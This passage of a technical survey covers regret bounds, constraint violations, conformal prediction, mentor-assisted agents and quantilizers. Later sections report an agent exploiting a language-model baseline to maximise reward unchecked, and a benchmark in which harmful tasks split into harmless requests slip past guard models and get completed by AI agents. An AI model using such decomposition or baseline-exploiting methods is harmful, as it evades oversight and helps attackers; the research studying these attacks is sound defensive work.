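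After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action. The losses are then the same as if the learner had always played it, which is the comparison that policy regret requires. If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's standard regret over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τR(N/τ) + Nm/τ + τ.

The original algorithm runs for N/τ rounds, each representing τ real rounds, which gives the term τR(N/τ). The term Nm/τ allows for up to m rounds at the start of each block in which the opponent still remembers the previous action. The last τ covers an incomplete block at the end.

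Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. For EXP3, R(J) grows like √J, so the first term grows like √(Nτ). The two terms balance when τ is proportional to N^(1/3), and the total then grows like N^(2/3).

With two actions, a memory of one move and a million rounds, the formula gives blocks of 47 rounds and a bound of about 42,700, which is 14 times EXP3's bound on standard regret. If the opponent remembers ten moves, the same blocks give a bound of about 235,000. Blocks of about 345 rounds reduce this to about 87,000, but choosing that length requires knowing the opponent's memory length in advance. The learner then repeats even an action with very high losses about 345 times before choosing again.

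The next table ignores constants and compares how fast regret can grow.

| Growth of regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round | Rounds until the average is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^(1/2) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| N^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 billion |
| N | 1,000,000 | 1 | never |

### Why a memory of one move is enough to slow learning

When Arora and colleagues published their method, nobody knew whether a better learner could beat N^(2/3). Studying a very simple opponent settled the question. This opponent fixes all losses in advance but adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever the learner changes its action, so it has to remember only the learner's previous move.

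In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) construct two actions whose losses follow the same random walk, except that one action's loss is always lower by N^(−1/3), where N is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this difference is 0.01. A learner that stays with one action observes only the random walk and cannot tell whether it has the better action. It can find out only by switching, and it needs on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches to detect a difference of 0.01 among random steps of size 1. With a penalty of 1 per switch, finding the better action adds about 10,000 to the learner's loss. If it avoids switching, it risks losing 0.01 in each of a million rounds, which also adds up to 10,000.

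A random walk eventually leaves any fixed range, so this argument does not cover losses that stay between 0 and 1. Dekel and colleagues solved this by building each loss on a selected earlier loss instead of the latest one. They find the earlier round by writing the current round's number in binary and changing the last 1 to a 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Over a million rounds, each loss is then the sum of at most 20 random steps, so the losses rarely drift far. The learner still has to switch often to learn anything.

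The following table gives the slowest growth of policy regret that a learner can guarantee, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | N^(1/2) | N^(1/2) |
| Oblivious, with a fee for switching | N^(1/2) | N^(2/3) |
| Remembers one move | N^(2/3) | N^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | N | N |

Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, proved that an opponent that remembers one move can force regret of order N^(2/3) over N rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the learner sees all losses. Their opponent bases the loss on the previous action instead of the current one, and adds a penalty for switching. The learner can then see the loss for every current action and still learn nothing about the actions it passed over in the previous round,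 so full information is no more useful than bandit feedback. Their lower bound is N^(2/3)/(500 log₂ N), which is only about 1 after a million rounds. Proofs of this kind show how fast regret must grow, but not that it is large over a realistic horizon.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settles the remaining logarithmic factor for opponents who add a cost when the learner switches actions. With k actions and N rounds, the best possible growth of regret is k^(1/3) N^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + N/k), so simple block repetition is slightly worse than optimal. Gan's learner switches at random moments within a block and gives most weight to the losses just before and after a switch, which helps cancel out what the two actions' losses have in common. It also briefly tries other actions, more often after high losses. With two actions and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about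 5.6, though the constants in the proof may outweigh it. The result assumes that losses are oblivious apart from the switching cost, so it does not replace block repetition against opponents who use their memory in other ways.

An opponent is easier to handle if its reactions follow a fixed and smooth rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games with many episodes in which the learner sees only part of the game's state. In each episode, the opponent reacts to the learner's last m policies according to a fixed rule, and similar policies lead to similar reactions. Policy regret then grows only as N^(1/2), where N is the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The learner rarely switches policies because it keeps each one until the data contradict its model of the game or until it reaches a time limit, which doubles with every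 new policy.

This result extends to opponents who never completely forget a move, provided the influence of old moves fades geometrically. It does not cover the opponent who punishes a first move forever. Arora mentions defending computer systems as an application, but the guarantee does not cover attackers who change methods or react abruptly to one particular move, as real attackers may do at any time.

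### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some games no learner can have both low policy regret and low standard regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard.

Their example uses payoffs instead of losses. The payoff in a round is 0 if the player's previous two actions differed. If they were the same, the payoff is 0.6 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. The best plan is never to switch, because switching gains 0.4 at once but makes the next round's payoff 0. This plan has no policy regret, but its standard regret is 0.4 per round, because the other action would have earned 1 in every round if the history had stayed the same. A player who alternates between two actions earns 0 in every round, and no other action would have earned more with the same history.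 This player therefore has no standard regret, but it earns 0.6 per round less than if it had never switched.

This version uses a payoff of 0.6 where the paper uses 1/2. At 1/2, a player who changes its action every second round also earns the maximum and has no regret of either kind, so the example works only with a slightly higher payoff.

A learning algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves hardly changes what it does next. EXP3 is one example. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears when both players use stable algorithms with low standard regret, because both then also have low policy regret. This is reassuring for markets in which every participant is trying to do well, but an attacker need not use such an algorithm.

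### Violations that cancel out

A cumulative guarantee can also hide bad steps. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost below a limit in each episode. For a self-driving car, the cost might be how far it strays from its lane. Let c_t be the expected cost of the agent's policy in episode t, and b the limit. There are two ways to add up the violations over N episodes:

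weak violation = Σ (c_t − b)

strong violation = Σ max(0, c_t − b)

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, pointed out that the weak sum allows "error cancellations", in which an over-cautious episode offsets an unsafe one. If the limit is 1 and the cost alternates between 1.5 and 0.5, the weak violation is zero but the strong violation is 0.25N. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, objected that driving carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in the previous one.

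Lagrangian methods, which are popular because they are efficient, produce such swings. They penalize violations, and the penalty rises after an unsafe episode, making the agent cautious, then falls until the agent breaks the limit again. The average over all episodes approaches the limit, but individual episodes may never settle. In simulations by Müller, Alatur and colleagues on a small random problem, the standard method kept violating the limit throughout. Changing the learning rate affected how often the swings occurred, but not their size.

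Efroni and colleagues gave linear programming methods whose strong violation grew only like √N, but they did not settle whether Lagrangian methods could also keep it growing more slowly than N. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reached √N with a Lagrangian method that needs much more computation. The efficient method from 2024 adds terms that damp the swings, but its bound grows like N^0.93. Ignoring constants, the agent would need about 10^43 episodes before this bound ensured that at most 1% of them exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. The method did much better in the simulations. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) then achieved √N with an efficient method, which reduces the number of episodes needed to a million.

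Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, limit the strong violation to a nearly constant total. Their agent aims for a stricter limit than the real one, with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. The margin must shrink no faster than the agent's errors, because under the strong definition a surplus in one episode can't offset a shortfall in another. The weak definition would only require the margins to outweigh the errors in total. The agent earns less reward as a result. Its regret, also counted without cancellation, grows like N^(5/6), which is 100,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 at a rate of √N. That may be worthwhile in automated anaesthesia, one of their examples, where a few severe errors can do irreversible harm.

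Cancellation can also distort the reward, because an agent that breaks the limit in some rounds may earn more than any safe policy and so offset its poor results in other rounds. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that the rounds that break the limit can offset at most V/δ of regret, where V is the strong violation and δ is the margin by which some available policy stays within the limit.

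Errors can also cancel between policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) addresses a warehouse problem in which a mixture of policies can nearly satisfy all constraints on average while individual policies violate different ones. The remedy is again to count only positive violations. The average can then be small only if most policies comply, and the operator can choose one that does.

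Strong violation still uses the expected cost of each policy, so an agent with no strong violation can exceed the limit in a particular episode by chance.

### Error rates that hide useless answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single guess, and aims for the set to miss the truth with a chosen probability α, such as 10%. The usual guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without this assumption by adjusting the working error level α_t after every round:

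α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next set larger, while a hit makes the next set slightly smaller. If the level falls below 0, the method gives the set of all possible answers, which cannot miss. Above 1, it gives the empty set, which always misses. The level therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

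|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γN).

With α and α₁ at 10% and γ = 0.005, as in the paper's experiments, the error rate over 10,000 rounds must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%. This holds for any data, including data from an adaptive adversary.

An adversary can make the guarantee useless even while it holds. Suppose the opponent always picks an outcome outside the set when one exists. With the same settings, the first 23 sets miss, the level falls below 0, and the next seven sets contain every possible outcome. The method then repeats a cycle of one miss and nine sets that contain every outcome. The long-run error rate is exactly 10%, but every set that excluded any outcome was wrong. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) warns more generally that the right long-run frequency does not rule out vacuous solutions or ensure reliable coverage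 at any individual time.

The method works much better when no adversary chooses the data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate, and it performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, it kept the error rate over two-year windows close to 10% even around the 2008 financial crisis, when a version without the adjustment failed.

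Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, use a stronger measure, which looks at the probability of a hit in each round given everything observed before it. They add up how far this probability is from its target:

Σ E| P(hit in round t, given the past) − (1 − α) |.

Under this history-conditional standard, a probability that is too high in one round cannot make up for one that is too low in another. A method can meet the standard only under some assumptions about the data. If the data are independent draws from a single distribution, ordinary conformal prediction keeps the sum to the order of √N.

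Gui and colleagues also determine how well a single method can meet this standard on such data while keeping a long-run guarantee on all data. Suppose the guarantee requires the average error to stay within a constant multiple of N^(−β) of α. If β is at most 1/2, a method can still keep the sum's growth to the order of √N. If β is larger, the sum must grow at least on the order of N^β.

The reason is that even a perfectly calibrated method's number of misses varies by chance. At α = 10%, it would average 100,000 misses in a million rounds, with a standard deviation of 300. A method guaranteed to stay much closer to 100,000 has to compensate for chance misses with sets that are deliberately too large, and for chance hits with sets that are too small. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has the strictest guarantee, β = 1, so the sum grows in proportion to N even on well-behaved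 data. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible growth for every β by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the number of misses is about to violate the long-run guarantee.

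## An agent that asks a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe

The learners in the previous section find out which actions are bad by trying them. This is acceptable when every loss is small, but not for a surgical robot, whose mistakes can cause irreparable harm. Plaut and colleagues call such harm a catastrophe, and study an agent that can instead ask a mentor, such as a supervising doctor or a backup driver, what to do. Their goal is an agent that avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor over a whole run, while needing help in a shrinking share of rounds.

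### Why a vanishing average is no comfort

The usual goal in learning theory, an average regret per round that goes to zero, is far too weak if each unit of loss is a chance of catastrophe. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in N rounds when every round carries the same risk.

| Risk per round | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 99.997% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
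| 1/N | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1/N^(4/3) | 19% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the risk per round falls from 10% to 0.1% as runs get longer, but catastrophe becomes more likely because the number of rounds grows faster than the risk shrinks. The total chance of catastrophe goes to zero only if the risk per round falls faster than 1/N.

Most proofs in learning theory exclude this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake or that it is reset to a safe starting point at regular intervals.

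### The product of payoffs

In each of N rounds, the agent of Plaut and colleagues sees an input x_t and then either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is, as in the first section, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet, so the payoffs multiply to the chance of getting through the whole run. The mentor follows a fixed policy π, which assigns one action to each input. When the agent asks, it learns the mentor's action and takes it. The agent's regret is

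∏ μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

where both products run over all N rounds and y_t is the mentor's action whenever the agent asks. If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's regret is 0.01, the agent has a 98% chance.

The expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should both go to zero as N grows. An agent that asks in every round has no regret but never becomes independent.

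Total regret shrinks as the planned length of the run, N, grows, because the agent knows N from the start and acts more cautiously in every round of a longer run. Regret does not shrink as a run goes on, since the agent cannot take back a risk.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to inputs it did not ask about. Plaut and colleagues describe each input by n numbers and assume what they call local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

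|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. If the agent treats x as though it were x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between them. Without some assumption of this kind, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, and the agent would have to avoid mistakes altogether.

### Tiny risks that add up to near-certain catastrophe

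Local generalization alone is not enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1. This means that for any such algorithm, there are settings in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

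The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal length. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action is almost as safe. Its payoff falls from 1 at the edges of the section to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest value that local generalization allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, learning which action is right in one section reveals nothing about the next.

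An agent that asks Q questions learns the right action in at most Q sections. In the others it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and a wrong guess adds an average risk of L/(4f). If Q is much smaller than f, the agent's chance of getting through N rounds is therefore about

e^(−NL/(8f)).

The proof needs more sections than questions, so that the agent asks no questions in most sections. It also needs fewer sections than rounds, because otherwise wrong guesses add too little risk of catastrophe. With f = N and L = 1, even an agent that guessed wrong in every round would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues choose f = √(QN), which lies between Q and N.

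With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the proof uses about 31,600 sections, and the questions cover about 3% of them. Each wrong choice adds a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the agent makes about 480,000 wrong choices, which together bring a 98% chance of catastrophe.

### Mentors whose policy an agent can learn

The construction works because the mentor's policy has no pattern, so the mentor's past answers never help the agent predict others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. They allow two versions of this assumption, which give an adversary different amounts of freedom.

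If the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses every input after seeing everything the agent has done. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. It is infinite even for some simple classes. Suppose the mentor operates on a patient whenever a measurement exceeds some cutoff between 0 and 1. An adversary who chooses the measurements can always pick the next one from the range where the cutoff might still lie, so the learner can be wrong every time.

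The other version covers such cutoffs by limiting the adversary. It requires only that the policy class have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. For cutoffs, this number is 1. The adversary may choose only the probability distribution from which each input is drawn, and no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. This resembles the limit in the section on rare failures, where no query could become more than w times as common. The bound on regret grows in proportion to 1/σ, so it becomes useless against an adversary who can concentrate on a very narrow range of inputs.

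### Few mistakes, and a limit on the cost of each

The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard learning method, with a rule for unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives each candidate policy a weight and follows a policy chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. The weight gradually shifts to policies that agree with the mentor, which limits the number of wrong actions. If there are infinitely many candidates, the agent uses a finite set that approximates them.

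Before the agent takes the action that Hedge proposes, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none within a set distance, it asks for help. If it finds one, local generalization ensures that the proposed action is at most slightly riskier than the mentor's.

A setting ε controls both parts of the algorithm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent takes at most about Nε wrong actions over N rounds. The distance that counts as similar is ε^(1/n), so each wrong action adds a risk of about ε^(1/n) at most. The regret is therefore at most about

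Nε × ε^(1/n).

Hedge asks about √(N/ε) questions, so a smaller ε buys safety with more questions. Unfamiliar inputs add up to about Dⁿ/ε questions, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = N^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives

regret of order N^(−1/(2n+1)) log N,

questions of order N^((4n+1)/(4n+2)),

where the second formula leaves out a logarithm and the factor for spread-out inputs. The next table uses only the leading powers of N, for a run of a million rounds.

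| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 100 | 2 |
| Largest added risk of each | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions | 100,000 | about 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, the agent makes fewer mistakes but has almost no control over how bad they are. Ten thousand examples spaced evenly along a line of length 1 are 0.0001 apart. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, they would be about 0.4 apart, so most new inputs are far from anything the agent has asked about.

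These numbers show how the bounds scale, but the full bounds are weaker because they include a factor of log N. That factor is about 14 here, which raises the first regret figure to 0.14 and the second above 1, where it gives no information. In ten dimensions, the leading power for regret does not reach 0.01 until the run is 10^42 rounds long. Even then the agent would ask for help in 10% of rounds, because the share of rounds in which it asks is always the square root of that power.

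If each answer took the mentor 30 seconds, 100,000 questions would take about 830 hours and 720,000 would take 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. Answering 100,000 questions might be practical for a fleet of machines that share one memory. With 720,000, the mentor would be doing most of the agent's job, and the bound still does not rule out catastrophe. Real inputs such as camera images contain thousands of numbers, so the method could only work well if a few features of those inputs determined which actions were safe.

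### Actions that change what comes next

The model so far compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to agents that must also perform a task and whose actions affect the situations they face later. The paper uses a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 each round and is never reset.

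The 2025 paper's "Heaven or Hell" example shows why such an agent needs help. One of two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent cannot tell which is which. It would face the same problem against the opponent in the previous section who punishes a first move for the rest of the game. Some definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, since no other action available there would do better. The paper instead compares the agent's run with a separate run in which the mentor acts from the start, much as policy regret does. The agent can avoid Hell by asking the mentor one question in the first round.

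Plaut and colleagues start with an algorithm that sees the right action after every round and modify it to learn only from questions it asks at random times. They then make it also ask for help in unfamiliar states, so that it avoids catastrophe. Finally, without changing the algorithm further, they prove that if its total regret for catastrophe is at most R in every setting the assumptions allow, it earns at most (N + 1)R less reward than the mentor over N rounds.

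The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. One part comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would have chosen in the agent's own states, and is at most R in total. The other comes from ending up in worse states than the mentor. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of avoiding such states, so a bound on catastrophe also limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. This drift reduces expected reward by at most R per round, or NR altogether.

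The lost reward and the number of questions are then both of order N^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out logarithms and other factors. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. By this estimate, the agent gives up about 3% of the maximum possible reward in one dimension and 53% in ten, and asks for help in the same share of rounds.

The paper also revises the rates for avoiding catastrophe. In one dimension, the new algorithm asks about a third as many questions as the original but has about three times the regret, 0.03 instead of 0.01. In ten dimensions, it asks about a quarter fewer questions and has nearly the same regret, 0.53. It learns faster because it uses the fact that one candidate policy, the mentor's own, always agrees with the mentor.

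As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor in an irreversible environment with infinitely many states while becoming self-sufficient. Earlier guarantees with mentors assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because approximating the policy class takes too much computation. They expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start would greatly reduce the number of questions, since it would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking.

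### Unsafe mentors and hostile inputs

Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe each round has a 63% chance of causing one over a million rounds, and an agent with a regret of 0.01 could reach 64%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. The mentor's policy also never changes in the model, whereas a person who answers thousands of routine questions may get tired or careless.

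The measure of similarity may be an even weaker point. The agent does not need to know L or the n numbers that describe an input, but it must be able to tell how far an input is from those it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to the score of an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those a system has encountered. The 2025 paper in effect assumes a perfect detector, and acknowledges that building one is a major open problem. It gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. Anyone who could build that measure would already know much of what the agent is supposed to learn from the mentor.

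Under the model's assumptions, an adversary who manufactures unfamiliar inputs cannot make the agent act recklessly, because the agent responds by asking the mentor. The attack uses up the mentor's time instead. In one dimension, with inputs at most 1 apart, unfamiliar inputs can trigger on the order of 10,000 questions in a million rounds, after which the agent has a similar example for every input. In ten dimensions, the figure is about 520,000. If the adversary can then spread the inputs twice as far apart, the bound rises by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and no longer rules out a question in every round. An operator might respond by capping the number of questions or letting the agent act without an answer, and either change would void the guarantee.

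An input that only looks familiar would be more dangerous, because the agent would act without asking for help, and the added risk could be far greater than one would expect from the input's distance to familiar ones. The theorem excludes such inputs by assuming local generalization, but an attacker who can study the detector may look for them, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

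Quantilizers are an older proposal for limiting an agent's risk, and they need no mentor during the run. Jessica Taylor developed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10%.

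If B(a) is the probability of action a under the baseline, the quantilizer takes it with probability

P(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

For any cost that is never negative, a quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If people would take some ruinous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in 100,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the ruinous action is. An agent that maximised expected utility would always take the ruinous action if its utility function mistakenly ranked that action highest.

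This guarantee covers one decision. If the agent quantilizes ten actions separately with q = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10 at each step, or 10^10 in total. If it treats all ten actions as one plan and quantilizes once, the probability can rise by a factor of at most 10. A disastrous sequence with a baseline probability of one in 10^12 could therefore have a probability of up to 1% in the first case and one in 100 billion in the second.

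Suppose an agent chooses between two actions ten times, the baseline decides by tossing a fair coin, and one of the 1,024 possible sequences is disastrous. With q = 0.5, an agent that quantilizes each choice always takes the action its utility function ranks higher. If that is the action in the disastrous sequence at every step, disaster is certain. An agent that quantilizes whole plans picks one of the best 512 sequences at random, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 512.

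In logarithms, the repeated limit is the basic composition rule from the section on privacy, with a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, at each step and 23 after ten steps. Advanced composition would not improve the limit, because every action a quantilizer takes has exactly 1/q times its baseline probability, apart from ties, so the losses never cancel.

The factor of 10^10 matters only when harm depends on the combination of actions. If each action does its own harm and the harms add up, the total expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's, even when the agent quantilizes every action separately. This bound holds only if earlier actions do not make later ones more dangerous, but they often do when an agent can change its surroundings.

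Quantilizing a whole plan is safer but leaves the agent less freedom. A factor of 10 spread evenly over ten actions allows only a factor of 1.26 per action, so the agent can do little more than avoid the worst fifth of ordinary actions at each step. Over 1,000 actions, it would have to act almost exactly like the baseline.

MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on the choice of baseline and works poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains the assumption behind the guarantee. A teacher may leave some possible failures out of a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. In the original version, whatever the reward function leaves out can only make an action worse. If ordinary behaviour also has hidden benefits that make up for hidden harms, a quantilizer may multiply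 the harms and lose the benefits.

The baseline may itself only imitate a trusted person. This is a problem for language models, which developers often train with a penalty on the KL divergence from a base model that predicts human text. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the base model's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the divergence over an agent's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a limit of 0.01 per step allows a total of 100 over 10,000 steps.

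A strict limit on the lifetime total can fail too. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but an imitator trained on too few examples gives it a probability of 1%. An agent can then take the action 1% of the time without diverging from the imitator at all, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could take it 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable theory of how the trusted person behaves and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each theory has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both fit past data equally well. If describing the variant takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give it at least a millionth of the original theory's weight. The agent can then wait for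 the event and maximise reward from that point on, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most 20 bits, however long it continues. More training data helps very little, because many simple events will still be unprecedented.

In an experiment with the language model Mixtral as the baseline, Cohen and colleagues found that an agent did exploit the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose a baseline that asks for help when it is uncertain what the trusted person would do, instead of spreading probability over guesses. They show that this would solve the problem in theory, but they could not test it because the ideal version requires too much computation.

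## Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that are each harmless, then combines the results. An agent that asks for help with unfamiliar inputs has no reason to ask when every request is routine. A filter that approves each request makes no mistake, so a guarantee limiting its mistakes still holds when the attacker finishes the task, no matter how strict the limit is.

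### A benchmark of split tasks

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built the DecompBench benchmark to measure how often AI agents complete harmful tasks split into harmless requests. They started with a catalogue of 335 neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message, and wrote 101 outlines of harmful tasks by hand. Each outline is a graph showing which steps need the results of others. A program filled the steps with suitable actions from the catalogue, and a language model turned the completed outlines into 253 realistic tasks. Almost half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

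Another language model split the tasks into 1,522 pieces, three to nine per task, with an average of six. It received only the harmful task and a description of the simulated company's systems, as a real attacker might. Its instructions were to put an operation and the details that make it harmful in separate requests.

Kothamasu and colleagues then gave each piece separately to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the pieces safe. The strictest guard flagged about 53 pieces, so at least 79% of the tasks would have passed it without a flag.

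A request can look harmless only because the harmful detail is in a file that it refers to without describing. A guard that opened the file first might catch such a request. But no guard that judges requests one at a time can catch a task made entirely of harmless ones.

In the main experiment, seven agents received each task either whole or in pieces. The researchers cleared the conversation after every piece, as though each came from a new account, so only changes to the company's systems carried over. A task counted as completed only if the final result passed every check.

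| Agent | Refused, whole task | Completed, whole task | Refused a piece, split task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% |

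Refusals only partly explain the lower completion rates of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 completed 43% of the split tasks, refused at least one piece in 15%, and failed the other 43% because of errors. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute such failures in the two strongest models to overthinking. Without these errors, and at the same refusal rate, Opus 5 would have completed 85%, so more capable agents could make these attacks more successful.

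The attacker needs a capable agent. A small model with its safety training removed refused none of the tasks when given them whole, but it didn't complete any either. Splitting a task lets an attacker use a stronger model that would refuse the whole task.

### How much a set of answers reveals

Sometimes the harm comes from what the attacker learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, give the example of someone who wants to defraud older people. A model should refuse to explain how, but it may answer separate questions about common scams and about gaining a person's trust. A carer or a charity might ask the same questions. The same thing happens with databases, where individually harmless counts can together reveal almost every record.

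Glukhov and colleagues measure what the answers reveal in total. Let p be the probability that the attacker gives to the forbidden answer before asking anything, and p′ the probability after reading all the replies. The leakage is

p′ × ln(p′/p).

The logarithm resembles the privacy loss in differential privacy. The factor p′ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up confident. A ninefold rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02. If several answers are forbidden, their leakages are added together.

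A safeguard meets the standard for k questions if the expected leakage stays below a limit, whichever questions the attacker picks and whichever starting beliefs the attacker has, within a specified set. Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues ask what a limit of ε on each single question implies. Their composition theorem bounds the total leakage by

kε + D₂ + D₃ + ⋯ + D_k,

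where D_j measures how far reply j still depends on the earlier replies once the forbidden answer is known. If the forbidden answer fully determines each reply, these terms are zero and the leakage simply adds up.

The extra terms can contain all the harm. Suppose a forbidden digit is the last digit of the sum of two random numbers, and each reply gives one of the numbers. Either number alone leaves all ten digits equally likely, so each reply leaks nothing and kε is zero. Together the numbers reveal the digit, and the resulting leakage of ln 10, or about 2.3, comes entirely from D₂.

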